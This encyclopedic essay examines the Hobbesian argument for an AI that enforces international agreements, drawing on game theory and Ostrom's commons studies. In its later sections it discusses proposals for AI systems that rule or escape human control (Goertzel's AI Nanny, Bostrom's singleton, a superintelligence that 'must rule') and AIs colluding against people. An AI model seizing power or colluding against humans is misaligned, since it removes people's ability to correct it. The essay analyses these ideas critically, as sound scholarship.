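# The Hobbesian case for an AI enforcer of collective-action agreements

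## Hobbes's argument and the structure of collective action problems

The Hobbesian case for an AI enforcer is an argument for using AI to make states and other parties keep their agreements. It starts from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim in *Leviathan* (1651) that agreements do not hold unless some power can punish whoever breaks them. No such power exists above states. According to the argument, this is why fishing fleets overfish the oceans, governments put off cutting their emissions, and rivals go on building weapons that all of them would rather do without. A sufficiently capable AI system might fill the gap if the parties gave it authority only to watch for breaches of a particular agreement, judge them and impose penalties. Critics mainly doubt that the system would stay limited. They fear that it would become the highest decision-maker in the world, or a tool of total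 control for whoever got hold of it.

Hobbes's version of the first step is narrower than this summary suggests, and some of what the summary omits is relevant to how much enforcement an agreement needs.

### Covenants and the sword

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes people living without a government, a condition later writers call the state of nature. He begins by arguing that these people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but never by enough to be safe, because the weakest can still kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has about the same hope of getting what he wants, and two people who want a thing they cannot share become enemies. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain.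 Diffidence, his word for distrust, makes them attack for safety, since a person who expects an attack does best to strike first. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion.

In Hobbes's argument, distrust causes most of the conflict. Many people would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds", but a few enjoy conquest for its own sake, and anyone who only defends will not last long against them. So the modest arm and attack too. People are at war, in Hobbes's sense, for as long as they have no assurance that others will leave them alone, even if nobody is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. While this insecurity lasts, nobody farms or builds much, because nobody can count on keeping the result.

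An obvious way out is to make a deal. In the next chapter, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes uses the word covenant for an agreement in which at least one party must perform later and is trusted to do so. Two neighbours who promise to hand in their weapons by spring have made a covenant, but a cow swapped for cash on the spot does not count because neither side has anything left to perform. Whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will performe after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger, and by performing he makes himself easier to attack. In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion therefore voids a covenant in which both sides have still to perform. The suspicion must rest on something new, since a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing. If a common power has enough force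 to compel both parties, the fear is no longer reasonable, and the party who has to go first is obliged to do so.

In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter, Hobbes says that the penalty for breaking an agreement must exceed the benefit a party expects from the breach. He also wants a judge, because even willing parties will disagree about whether someone did a thing and whether the agreement forbade it. He disqualifies anyone who is judging his own case or who stands to gain more from one side's victory than from the other's. An AI enforcer would need the same neutrality, applying the agreed terms without favouring any party, including the one that built it.

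Hobbes did think it rational to keep some covenants even without a power to enforce them. His "Foole" holds that people may reasonably break a covenant whenever doing so benefits them. Hobbes replies that nobody survives the state of nature without allies, and that a known promise-breaker keeps his allies only through their mistakes, which he cannot sensibly rely on. This reply applies to a party whose partner has already performed, but it gives no one a reason to perform first.

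Hobbes sees one remedy for that party. He sets it out in the seventeenth chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, where he writes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He first rejects weaker arrangements. A small alliance gives no security, since a few extra men on the other side can tip the balance against it. A large crowd does no better if its members each follow their own judgement, because they get in one another's way. An alliance for a single war falls apart once the enemy has gone. Hobbes concludes that everyone must agree with everyone else to hand all their power and strength to one man or one assembly, and to count that sovereign's acts as their own. This sovereign is the Leviathan of the title. Hobbes held that a sovereign's authority could not be limited without ending the sovereignty, whereas the case for an AI enforcer depends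 on limiting the enforcer's authority.

### Free riders, public goods and commons

In the same chapter, Hobbes notes that bees and ants live together peacefully without government. One of his explanations is that their common good is the same as their private good. Among people the two often differ, and where they do there may be a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2003) uses the example of cars. If every driver pays a little extra for a cleaner car, everyone breathes better air. But a driver who does not pay breathes the same air, and the exhaust from one car makes almost no difference to it. This driver is a free rider, a party that benefits from others' restraint or contribution without making its own.

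Clean air is a public good because nobody can keep other people from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. It is also hard to keep people out of a commons, such as a fishery or a shared pasture, but whatever one user takes is gone for the others. People free ride on a public good by not contributing to it, and on a commons by taking too much. Climate change involves both, since a stable climate is a public good and the atmosphere's limited room for greenhouse gases is a commons.

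The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested individuals will not act in their common interest unless the group is quite small, or unless coercion or some other special device makes them. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, points out that Olson was less pessimistic than people who quote this line tend to assume. He left open whether intermediate-sized groups would cooperate, and he measured size by how noticeable each member's actions are rather than by the number of members. On that measure, a handful of nuclear powers watching one another closely might count as a small group even though they contain billions of people.

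### The herder game

The political economist Elinor Ostrom opens her book *Governing the Commons* with a model of two herders who share a pasture. The pasture can feed a certain number of animals for a season. Each herder can graze half that number, or "defect" and graze as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. If both keep to half, each earns a profit of 10 units. If both defect, they ruin the pasture and each earns 0. If only one defects, he earns 11 and the other loses 1.

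If a herder's neighbour shows restraint, the herder gets 10 by doing the same and 11 by defecting. If the neighbour defects, the herder gets −1 by showing restraint and 0 by defecting. Defecting leaves him one unit better off in either case, which is what game theorists mean when they say that defection *dominates*. His neighbour reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 10 each.

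This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the general definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out, *T* is the temptation payoff to a lone defector, *R* the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection and *S* the payoff to the "sucker" who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever

*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*,

and here the four numbers are 11, 10, 0 and −1. Trust does not help. Suppose a herder thinks that his neighbour will restrain with probability *p*. Restraining then brings him 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, on average, and defecting brings him 11*p*. He is one unit better off defecting whatever *p* is, even if he is certain that his neighbour will keep his word. The two could meet beforehand and solemnly promise to restrain, and so long as the promise changed none of the payoffs, each would still do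 better by breaking it.

A second version of the game in *Reflections on the commons* adds a central authority that fines every defector 2 units. The table gives one herder's profit in each case. Its last column shows a variant with a smaller reward for defecting alone.

| Neighbour | Herder | No enforcer | Certain fine of 2 | No enforcer, lone defector earns 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 10 | 10 | 10 |
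| Restrains | Defects | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Defects | Restrains | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With the fine in place, a herder whose neighbour restrains earns 10 by restraining and 9 by defecting. If the neighbour defects, the herder earns −1 by restraining and −2 by defecting. Restraint now dominates, and both herders earn 10. Any certain fine above 1 would do the same, because a herder gains exactly 1 by defecting. This illustrates Hobbes's rule that the penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the agreement. Neither herder ends up paying the fine, and the threat of it leaves each 10 units better off.

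The result depends heavily on Ostrom's stated assumptions that the authority knows how many animals the meadow can bear, sees everything the herders do, punishes every breach and nothing else, and costs nothing to run. She then shows that the dilemma returns if the enforcer makes enough mistakes. She built the game to lay out the reasoning of people who want central control of natural resources, not to recommend it. She objects that they treat the users of a commons like the prisoners in the original story, who cannot change the rules a district attorney has imposed on them, even though herders and fishers can sometimes change theirs. The game therefore shows that a well-informed enforcer would be sufficient to save the meadow, but not that one is necessary.

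### When the parties need only confidence

The only change in the last column of the table is that a herder who overgrazes alone earns 8 instead of 11, perhaps because his neighbours stop buying from him. He now prefers to restrain if his neighbour does, since 10 is better than 8, but he still prefers to overgraze if his neighbour overgrazes. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both restrain and one in which both overgraze, because in each case neither herder can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

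Trust does help here. Restraining brings 11*p* − 1 on average, as before, but defecting brings only 8*p*, so a herder does better to restrain whenever *p* is above one third. Someone who counted the animals and reported honestly could give the herders enough confidence in one another to restrain, without any power to fine them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report would give them no reason to restrain, at least if they meet only once. Whether a failed agreement needs an enforcer or only a trustworthy witness therefore depends on which of the two games the parties are playing. The games are easy to confuse because two herders may ruin the meadow in either one.

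Philosophers disagree about which game Hobbes was describing. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) reviews the dispute. John Rawls and David Gauthier read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. That reading fits poorly with Hobbes's modest people, who would prefer a general peace to a successful attack. Michael Moehler reads it as an assurance game, which makes distrust central, as Hobbes did. But an assurance game has a stable peaceful outcome, so it cannot show that war must follow, and it leaves out the conquerors Hobbes includes. In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, people differ in how much they care about how their holdings compare with those of others, and nobody is sure how much anyone else cares. Trust unravels until even people with no wish to dominate find it safest to attack.

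The mixed case seems closest to the text. In the herders' version, one herder would earn 11 by defecting alone and the other would earn 8. The first defects whatever the second does. The second would restrain if the first did, but he knows the first will defect, so he defects too and gets 0 instead of −1. One player with a dominant reason to defect is therefore enough to ruin the outcome for both, provided the other knows about it. A small penalty can fix this. If the first herder alone faces a certain fine of 2 for defecting, he restrains, and the second then restrains willingly. In a world like this, an enforcer would serve to deter a minority and thereby reassure everyone else.

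### From persons to states

Hobbes saw that his argument seemed to apply to governments as well. Kings, he writes in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, are always in "the state and posture of Gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, and he calls this a posture of war. He says in the seventeenth chapter that cities and kingdoms now behave as small families once did, weakening their neighbours by force and secret arts because they have no other security. Yet he never proposed a sovereign over the sovereigns. He reasons that rulers protect their subjects' work by keeping up their guard, so the misery of the state of nature does not follow. Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), adds the scholar Hedley Bull's point that states share the predicament of people without a government but are not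 at similarly great risk, and so do not have to respond in the same way. A kingdom with an army on its frontier is much harder to destroy than a person, whom anyone can kill in his sleep.

Hobbes's reason for stopping at the border rests on the facts of his time, and later writers who call for a global Leviathan mostly argue that those facts have changed. If a war or a spoiled climate can ruin the subjects whom a sovereign is supposed to protect, his reason no longer holds. Grewal traces such calls through the literature on thermonuclear weapons, including a book by Furio Cerutti that treats global warming alongside the bomb. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay made the phrase "the tragedy of the commons" famous, wrote ten years later that a crowded world could avoid ruin only if people answered to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches", which he called Leviathan,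 after Hobbes. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) takes Hobbes's account of why people need a government to keep the peace and applies it to the whole world. However, according to a 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically no one in the academic debates endorses a coercive, centralised world authority, and the entry treats Alexander Wendt, who argues that a world state is inevitable, as something of an outlier. A later version notes that most liberal theorists who reject a world state still want international institutions with enough authority to modify the powers of states. An enforcer confined to a single agreement would resemble those institutions more than a world government, for as long as it stayed confined.

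## The case for an AI enforcer, premise by premise

The argument for creating an AI enforcer has seven premises.

1. Major shared problems, such as overfishing, climate change and arms races, have the structure of collective action problems.
2. They persist chiefly because nobody enforces the agreements that would solve them.
3. No existing body is both strong enough to enforce those agreements and neutral, because any state with the strength is itself a party.
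4. A capable AI could monitor, judge and sanction accurately and neutrally.
5. The parties could confine its power to a mandate, meaning a fixed list of agreements, powers and territory.
6. The parties could bring it into being.
7. The expected harm of having it is smaller than the expected harm of going without.

If all seven claims hold, the parties should create the enforcer. Most writers on the subject defend only some of these claims. Several claims are easy to accept when read loosely, but those loose readings do not support the conclusion.

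### What the premises have to mean

Overfishing calls for an enforcer only if at least one party whose conduct matters would do better by not holding back, whatever the others do. If no party is in that position, an honest count of the catch may be all they need. The parties must also all stand to gain from shared restraint, or they have no common interest to protect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses the race to build advanced AI as a coordination failure, notes that some people deny there is a common interest in that race because they think the benefits of rapid deployment are worth the costs. An enforcer cannot resolve that disagreement and could only impose one side's answer on the other.

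The argument requires that shared problems persist because agreements to solve them lack an enforcer, so that adding one would make most of the trouble go away. Showing that many international agreements lack an enforcer and that many shared problems persist does not establish this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the causal claim about AI companies, which it says cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without some outside enforcement, even when they want to. *freeing thucydides*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes it about war. The post draws on the political scientist James Fearon for the point that rivals can almost always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and on Robert Powell for the point that they often cannot commit themselves to it. It concludes that they lack "an enforcer that can detect and punish defection".

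To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. Today the established power would win with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to it and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to its rising rival. Both would do better with a 70–30 split. But if the odds will have reversed in twenty years, the rival will then be able to get 60 by fighting and will no longer settle for 30. The established power foresees being left with at most 40, so, ignoring what each side gains in the meantime, it does better to attack now and get 60. An enforcer could prevent this war by ensuring that the rival would face a penalty of more than 30 for reopening the settlement. That is nearly a third of the territory's value, which gives some idea of how powerful an enforcer over great powers would have to be.

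Agreements also fail for reasons that punishment does not address. Some parties never join, and an enforcer with power over states that had not signed could not claim to have their consent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists new administrations abandoning the safety standards their predecessors negotiated as an obstacle to cooperation. An enforcer could stop that, but sometimes only by overruling voters who had elected the new government to abandon those standards.

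Some problems also have remedies other than an enforcer. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a multi-part essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, imagines that everyone can suddenly buy glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could give up their privacy norms, shield their homes and bodies, or have a state ban them and inspect everyone's glasses. Only the ban requires a Leviathan. The essay uses the glasses as a metaphor for AI and is more hopeful about defensive technology.

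The claim that no existing body is both strong and neutral looks easier to defend. A great power has the strength, but it fishes, emits greenhouse gases and builds weapons like the others, so it would be judging its own case, which Hobbes ruled out. An international court may be neutral, but it has no forces to compel a great power. But the conclusion follows only if the premise also covers bodies that people could set up. If states were willing to give an AI the means to punish them, they could presumably give the same means to a human agency staffed from small countries with no stake in the outcome. The argument therefore supports an AI enforcer in particular only if the AI would be more accurate than that agency, or harder to bribe and threaten.

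Accuracy here means *d* − *e*, where *d* is the probability that the enforcer punishes a real breach and *e* is the probability that it punishes a compliant party by mistake. If the penalty is *F*, a party does better by keeping the agreement only if (*d* − *e*) × *F* is greater than the gain from breaking it. A rise in the probability of mistaken punishment therefore weakens deterrence as much as an equal rise in the probability of missing a breach. The enforcer must also be neutral, and the parties must be able to see that it is. A government that suspects the system of favouring the country that built it has something close to the reasonable suspicion that, for Hobbes, releases a party from performing first.

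The premise that the enforcer is confined to a mandate must cover what it is able to do as well as what it is permitted to do, because an AI that can stop a great power's fishing fleet can probably stop its merchant ships too, whatever the treaty says. The premise must also stay true for as long as the enforcer exists. The second part of the Foundation for American Innovation essay cites a reason to doubt that it will. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905, and found that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor their agents. An AI would make monitoring much cheaper again. But the study covers a national government in a growing country, so it is weak evidence about a body that starts with a single treaty.

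The argument requires that the parties could create the enforcer without already having one. States that cannot trust one another to limit their missiles would have to trust one another to build, fund and submit to a machine that enforces the limits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* considers placing all development of transformative AI in a single global project, and expects deep mistrust among the major powers over who would control it. The founding agreement may be easier to keep than later ones, because the parties have to keep it only until the enforcer can act, but each of them could still cheat before then.

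Finally, the fair comparison is between an enforcer and the best arrangement the parties could make without one, which may be a good deal better than what they have now. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a 10 per cent risk of some catastrophe and that an enforcer would halve it. If a malfunctioning or stolen enforcer would be as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of that happening must be below 5 per cent for the enforcer to be worth having. If it would be twice as bad, perhaps because nobody could ever undo it, the chance must be below 2.5 per cent. But suppose an AI that only watched and reported, with no power to punish, would remove 3 of those 5 percentage points. The power to punish would then remove only the other 2, so its dangers should be weighed against 2 points rather than 5.

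The argument depends most on the claims about enforcement and the mandate. If missing enforcement is a minor cause of these failures, even a perfect enforcer would achieve little. If nobody can confine the enforcer's power to the mandate, the parties have less reason to create it and more harm to expect from it, which weakens two other premises. Accuracy and neutrality matter too, but they come in degrees, and the parties could test an AI's judgement on old disputes before giving it any power. Such tests would not show them how it would behave once it was stronger than they were.

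### Adviser, monitor, judge and sanctioner

Saying that an AI "governs" an agreement conflates four roles, and people who object to one may not object to the others. The table shows these roles for the two herders in the prisoner's dilemma version of their game, where, if one herder restrains, the other earns 10 by restraining too and 11 by overgrazing.

| Office | What the AI does | Restrain | Overgraze |
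|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Estimates how many animals the meadow can feed and proposes a limit | 10 | 11 |
| Monitor | Counts the animals and tells both herders | 10 | 11 |
| Judge | Rules on whether a herder broke the limit, for instance if they disagree about newborn calves | 10 | 11 |
| Sanctioner | Fines the herder 2 for a breach | 10 | 9 |

Only the sanctioner itself changes what the herder gains by cheating. A verdict against him is, in Hobbes's terms, still only words. The advice, the count and the verdict may have effects if other people act on them. If the AI finds the herder guilty and his neighbours stop buying from him, that may be enough to make him hold back. But then the neighbours are punishing him, and they can stop whenever they like. An AI that only advises, monitors and judges has no power over the parties beyond what they choose to give it each time. A Leviathan needs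 the power to sanction because it must be able to compel the parties when they would rather not comply.

In practice, judging and sanctioning can be hard to separate. Suppose states pay deposits into a common account and automatically lose them if the AI rules that they broke the agreement. The AI is then imposing sanctions, though mild ones, since a state that walks away loses only its deposit. How strong an enforcer an agreement needs depends on how much a party could gain by cheating.

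Some of what people want from an enforcer is monitoring, which a machine could do without weapons. *freeing thucydides* asks for a body that can also "safely receive and verify private information", since states fight partly because they hide or exaggerate their strength and so cannot find a settlement both would accept. A government that would never show its arsenal to a rival might show it to a machine that reported only whether the agreed limit had been kept.

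*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes a way for states to commit themselves without an enforcer above them. A state's own AI agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty, so they would not help a government cheat. This could address the problem of the rising power that cannot bind its future self, provided that other states can check which agents it is using and that it cannot replace them with ones that would breach the treaty.

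### Enforcing agreed terms and imposing welfare

An AI with the power to punish might use it to hold the parties to their agreement, or to make them do what it calculates is best for them.

Suppose two countries share a fishery and agree to catch no more than 50,000 tonnes each a year. Crops fail in one of them, and its fleet lands 60,000 tonnes to feed people on the coast. The treaty makes no exception. An AI that enforces agreed terms imposes the penalty, and the hungry country can ask its partner to waive it or amend the treaty. An AI that maximises welfare might well allow the extra catch, since hungry people gain more from 10,000 tonnes of fish than the other country loses. It might even cut the other country's quota to make room.

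With the second AI, the richer country no longer knows what it has signed, though many people would sympathise with what that AI does. The country's quota now depends on the AI's yearly estimate of everybody's needs, so it has a reason to exaggerate its own needs. An enforcer that improves the terms as it goes along reduces the confidence the treaty was supposed to give each side about what the other would do. The case for an AI enforcer therefore supports only the first AI, because the argument's premises are all about agreements that the parties would like to be able to keep. However, the first AI will enforce harsh or stupid terms as faithfully as wise ones, and it does nothing for people harmed by an agreement they had no part in making.

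The best-known proposal for a controlling AI falls mostly on the welfare side of this line. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would keep the planet safe while humanity worked out how to create a much greater intelligence without disaster. Its mandates would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods, and preventing any technology that would threaten its work. No group of states has agreed to those goals as terms. His safeguard is a strong inhibition against doing what "a strong majority of humans would oppose", which on its face lets the machine do things that a bare majority opposes.

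Goertzel's argument also starts from a different problem. He reasons that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets small groups do ever more damage with ever less skill and money, and that people are losing the ability to watch for it. He thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably stayed friendly. None of this depends on states breaking their promises. He and Hobbes share the analogy with government. Goertzel dislikes government but considers it necessary, and he expects dangerous technology to make a nanny necessary in the same way.

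He requires the machine to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is arbitrary. One of his premises is that restraining technology permanently or for a very long time would be undesirable. His later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a nanny that would hold back superhuman AI forever. He grants that setting up a nanny would "sort of" require a world government, and says that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now or one party would have to install the machine without asking the rest.

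According to the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that programming a safe nanny would mean solving most or all of the problems its builders hoped to postpone. This is a strong objection to an AI with goals as open-ended as abolishing scarcity. It is less clear how far it applies to an AI that counts fishing boats and issues fines, since the terms of a treaty are much easier to write down than human welfare. But the objection would apply to that AI too if fining a great power required the nanny's robots and surveillance.

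### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise leaves people alone goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and gave a superintelligent machine as one example. He suggested that such a machine might go almost unnoticed in daily life, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. He said it could solve problems such as arms races, a race to colonise space that would burn up its resources, and a single group using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. He also warned against assuming that it would micromanage or expand its powers as large human bureaucracies tend to.

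This is the closest the early literature comes to a limited AI enforcer, but only the machine's behavior is limited. It counts as a singleton because nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom says that a machine in that position might choose to do very little, but that doesn't mean anyone could hold it to that choice.

Fourteen years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gave the argument for stronger enforcement its most developed form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition,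 states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

One of Nick Bostrom's "black ball" technologies might let almost anyone destroy a city, or prove disastrous by accident. Two of his other scenarios are collective action problems, one among states and one among the public. In "safe first strike", whichever power attacks first survives almost unharmed, so fear alone could start a war. In "worse global warming", millions of people each gain a little by doing something that ruins the climate when they all do it. He writes that with effective global governance, the solution to the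 first-strike problem "becomes trivial", because the governing body can ban destructive use and send inspectors. In the climate case, it "could compel every state to do its part". He adds that waiting for the danger to become obvious may not work, because states can take decades to negotiate an agreement and may not have that long.

Bostrom's use of "trivial" is a weaker claim than it seems, because he defines effective governance as the ability to make states cooperate even when they have very strong reasons to cheat or refuse to sign. A body with that ability could unsurprisingly solve the problem, but the difficulty is in creating one. He does not propose that an AI should govern, nor does he require the enforcer to be neutral. Under his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would theoretically be sufficient. His argument therefore supports the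 claim that missing enforcement is dangerous, but gives very little support to the claim that the enforcer should be a neutral machine with a narrow mandate. He also says that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance.

Explicitly Hobbesian versions have since appeared, mostly in blogs. The essay *Lev-AI-athan* describes an AI Leviathan as a single well-controlled system, or an agency that uses AI, with the power to "enforce existential security". States might create it by a covenant in which each gives up the right to build or use AI weapons on its own, or the first group to build a sufficiently advanced AI might impose it on the rest. Only the covenant fits the argument for a neutral enforcer, since a Leviathan imposed by one group belongs to that group. The essay calls for oversight, sunset clauses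 and fail-safes, and acknowledges that Hobbes largely rejected limits on the sovereign. *The ASI Leviathan* goes much further and argues that a superintelligence "must rule to shepherd human flourishing", which would impose welfare on people with little agreement from them. The Foundation for American Innovation instead uses "AI Leviathan" to warn of a global system of surveillance and social credit that frightened governments might adopt to restore order.

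The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks uses the phrase "AI Leviathan" differently, for a group of many AI systems that band together, with human help, to stop any one AI from exploiting the rest or seizing power. He takes the model from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups keep would-be tyrants down by uniting against them. Hendrycks's Leviathan polices AIs, whereas the enforcer in the seven-premise argument polices states and other parties to an agreement. Hendrycks accepts that the members might collude against people, and says that the scheme would be useless if one agent were stronger than all the others combined. An AI enforcer over states has to be stronger than any one of them, but it could in principle be weaker than all of them combined, in which case they could still remove it by acting together.

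## Whether shared resources need an outside enforcer

The argument's second premise is that shared problems persist chiefly because nobody enforces the agreements that would solve them. This is easiest to test on pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, because some communities have ruined theirs while others have used them for centuries, and field researchers have often recorded who enforced the rules.

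### Hardin's case for coercion

In his 1968 essay, Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where a herder keeps all the profit from an extra animal but shares the damage with every other user. Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would help, since the people who respond to them hold back while the rest take what they leave. He called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and gave ordinary examples such as parking fines.

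That phrase leaves open who does the coercing, but many readers assumed it had to be the state. William Ophuls concluded in 1973 that people could escape the tragedy of the commons only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan". A year later Robert Heilbroner thought it might take "iron governments", perhaps military ones, to control ecological problems. Ostrom (1990) reports in *Governing the Commons* that governments widely followed the advice to centralise control of grazing land, forests and fisheries, particularly in the Third World.

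Ostrom's first objection is that an outside authority often knows too little. If an inspector in her herder game judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, both herders still overgraze, and the fines leave each of them 1.4 units worse off than they would be with no inspector. Restraint becomes the better choice for each herder only if the inspector is right more than 75 per cent of the time. The herders use the same meadow every year and can see each other's animals, so they are usually better informed than he is.

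Ostrom then adds a version of the game in which the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. They sign only if each herder's share of the fee is less than the 10 units he gains from cooperating. Businesses already use private arbitrators in this way, and sports leagues employ their own officials. Ostrom's model still includes an enforcer, and it assumes the enforcer never fails. But because the herders choose the terms and can refuse the service, her hired enforcer is closer than Hobbes's sovereign to the AI enforcer with a limited mandate.

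### A Swiss pasture and a Spanish river

The villagers of Törbel, in Switzerland, own their high summer pasture in common, and the land has stayed productive for centuries. In 1483 villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate it, and a rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom draws on, reported in the 1970s that the village still enforced this rule. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the quota, and the official keeps half the fine. Cheating is hard to hide because someone already has to count the cows when they reach the pasture, to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. The villagers themselves vote on the statutes, and buying land in Törbel does not give an outsider the right to graze animals on the pasture.

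Farmers around Valencia face a stronger temptation, because little rain falls there and a farmer with a dry field may be standing next to a full canal. They have shared the River Turia under their own rules for at least 550 years. The farmers on each of seven canals elect a syndic, who must farm land on that canal and who runs it with a small staff of guards. When water is short, as it usually is, the farmers take turns in a fixed order down the canal. Each farmer takes what his crops need without wasting any, and if he is not ready when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. The next farmer in line is therefore usually close by, watching the one ahead of him, and both can watch the guards whose wages they pay.

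Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court made up of the syndics, who are farmers. It meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral and allows no lawyers. The syndics question the people involved and decide at once, under the rules of the canal concerned. The syndic of that canal takes no part in the decision, so the court goes a fair way toward answering Hobbes's objection to people judging their own case.

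The best record of the fines comes from Castellón, where farmers ran a similar system. Its books list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and the books show about 200 such thefts, or 0.8 per cent of the opportunities. The guards must have missed some, but even if there were four times as many thefts, farmers would have kept to the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

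They did so although the fines were tiny, "a few pennies at the most" according to the historian Thomas Glick, and lower for people who could not afford to pay. The water was almost certainly worth more than that to a farmer whose crop was dying, so the fines should not have deterred him if Hobbes was right that the penalty must exceed the gain. The fine was probably only a small part of the penalty, since a farmer caught stealing also lost standing among neighbours whom he and his children would depend on for decades.

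### Who watches, and why small fines can be enough

Someone who punishes a cheat spends time on it and may make an enemy, while everybody else shares the benefit. Punishment is therefore a public good, and people have a reason to leave it to others. A group that can protect a shared resource only by punishing free riders seems to need a way to get its members to punish before it can start.

Ostrom answers that the rules can make watching easy or rewarding. A Valencian farmer waiting for water can watch his neighbour with almost no effort, and the official in Törbel earns money from each fine. Ostrom also borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's term *quasi-voluntary compliance* for when people willingly keep a rule as long as they see most others keeping it, but know that they will be punished if caught breaking it. Such people have their own reason to watch, because they want to know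 how many others are cheating so that they are not the only ones keeping the rule.

Two of the eight "design principles" that Ostrom found in long-lasting systems follow from this. The users themselves, or people who answer to them, do the monitoring, and sanctions are graduated, starting low and rising with the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. A small first fine reminds an otherwise honest person that others are watching and reassures his neighbours, whereas a heavy one may turn him against the rules. Repeat offenders are punished more severely, and in some of the Japanese villages she describes, the final penalty was banishment.

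One Japanese case shows how much judgement enforcement can involve. A village patrolman in Hirano found thirty people, some of them heads of leading households, cutting poles on common land before the official opening day. They needed the poles to hold up their vegetables and believed the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village fined them, but it accepted a donation to the school instead of the usual payment in sake. An enforcer that only applied agreed terms could not be this lenient unless the parties had thought to write leniency into them.

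Ostrom chose these systems because they had lasted, so they show that self-enforcement is possible but not how often it works. Some of the other systems she studied failed.

### A village that could not keep newcomers out

In Mawelle, on the southern tip of Sri Lanka, about 300 fishers caught anchovies by hauling half-mile nets onto a beach with room for only two nets at a time. They had worked out an elaborate rotation to give every net a fair turn on the better side of the beach at the best time of day. It worked well with about 20 nets. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, who spent two years there, never saw a dispute about the order, although the village was violent and three men were murdered during his stay.

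The fishers could not limit the number of nets. A 1933 law capped it at the number then in use, and the village registered 32, but nobody enforced the cap. A new road and an ice factory then pushed up the price of fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. Local fishers petitioned for a limit several times and won one in 1946, which slowed the growth. In the 1960s, two faction leaders used their connections with politicians to register 24 more nets. The other fishers tried to keep these nets out by restarting the rotation before the first new net's turn came. When both sides launched nets at once, they fought at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. The total reached 108, and most owners of a single share no longer earned a living from it.

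Mawelle did need someone with the power to enforce the cap, as a Hobbesian would argue, but a body with that power already existed, and politicians used it to override the limit most fishers wanted. If the village had been free to exclude newcomers, it might have managed without the state, though Alexander's account cannot prove that.

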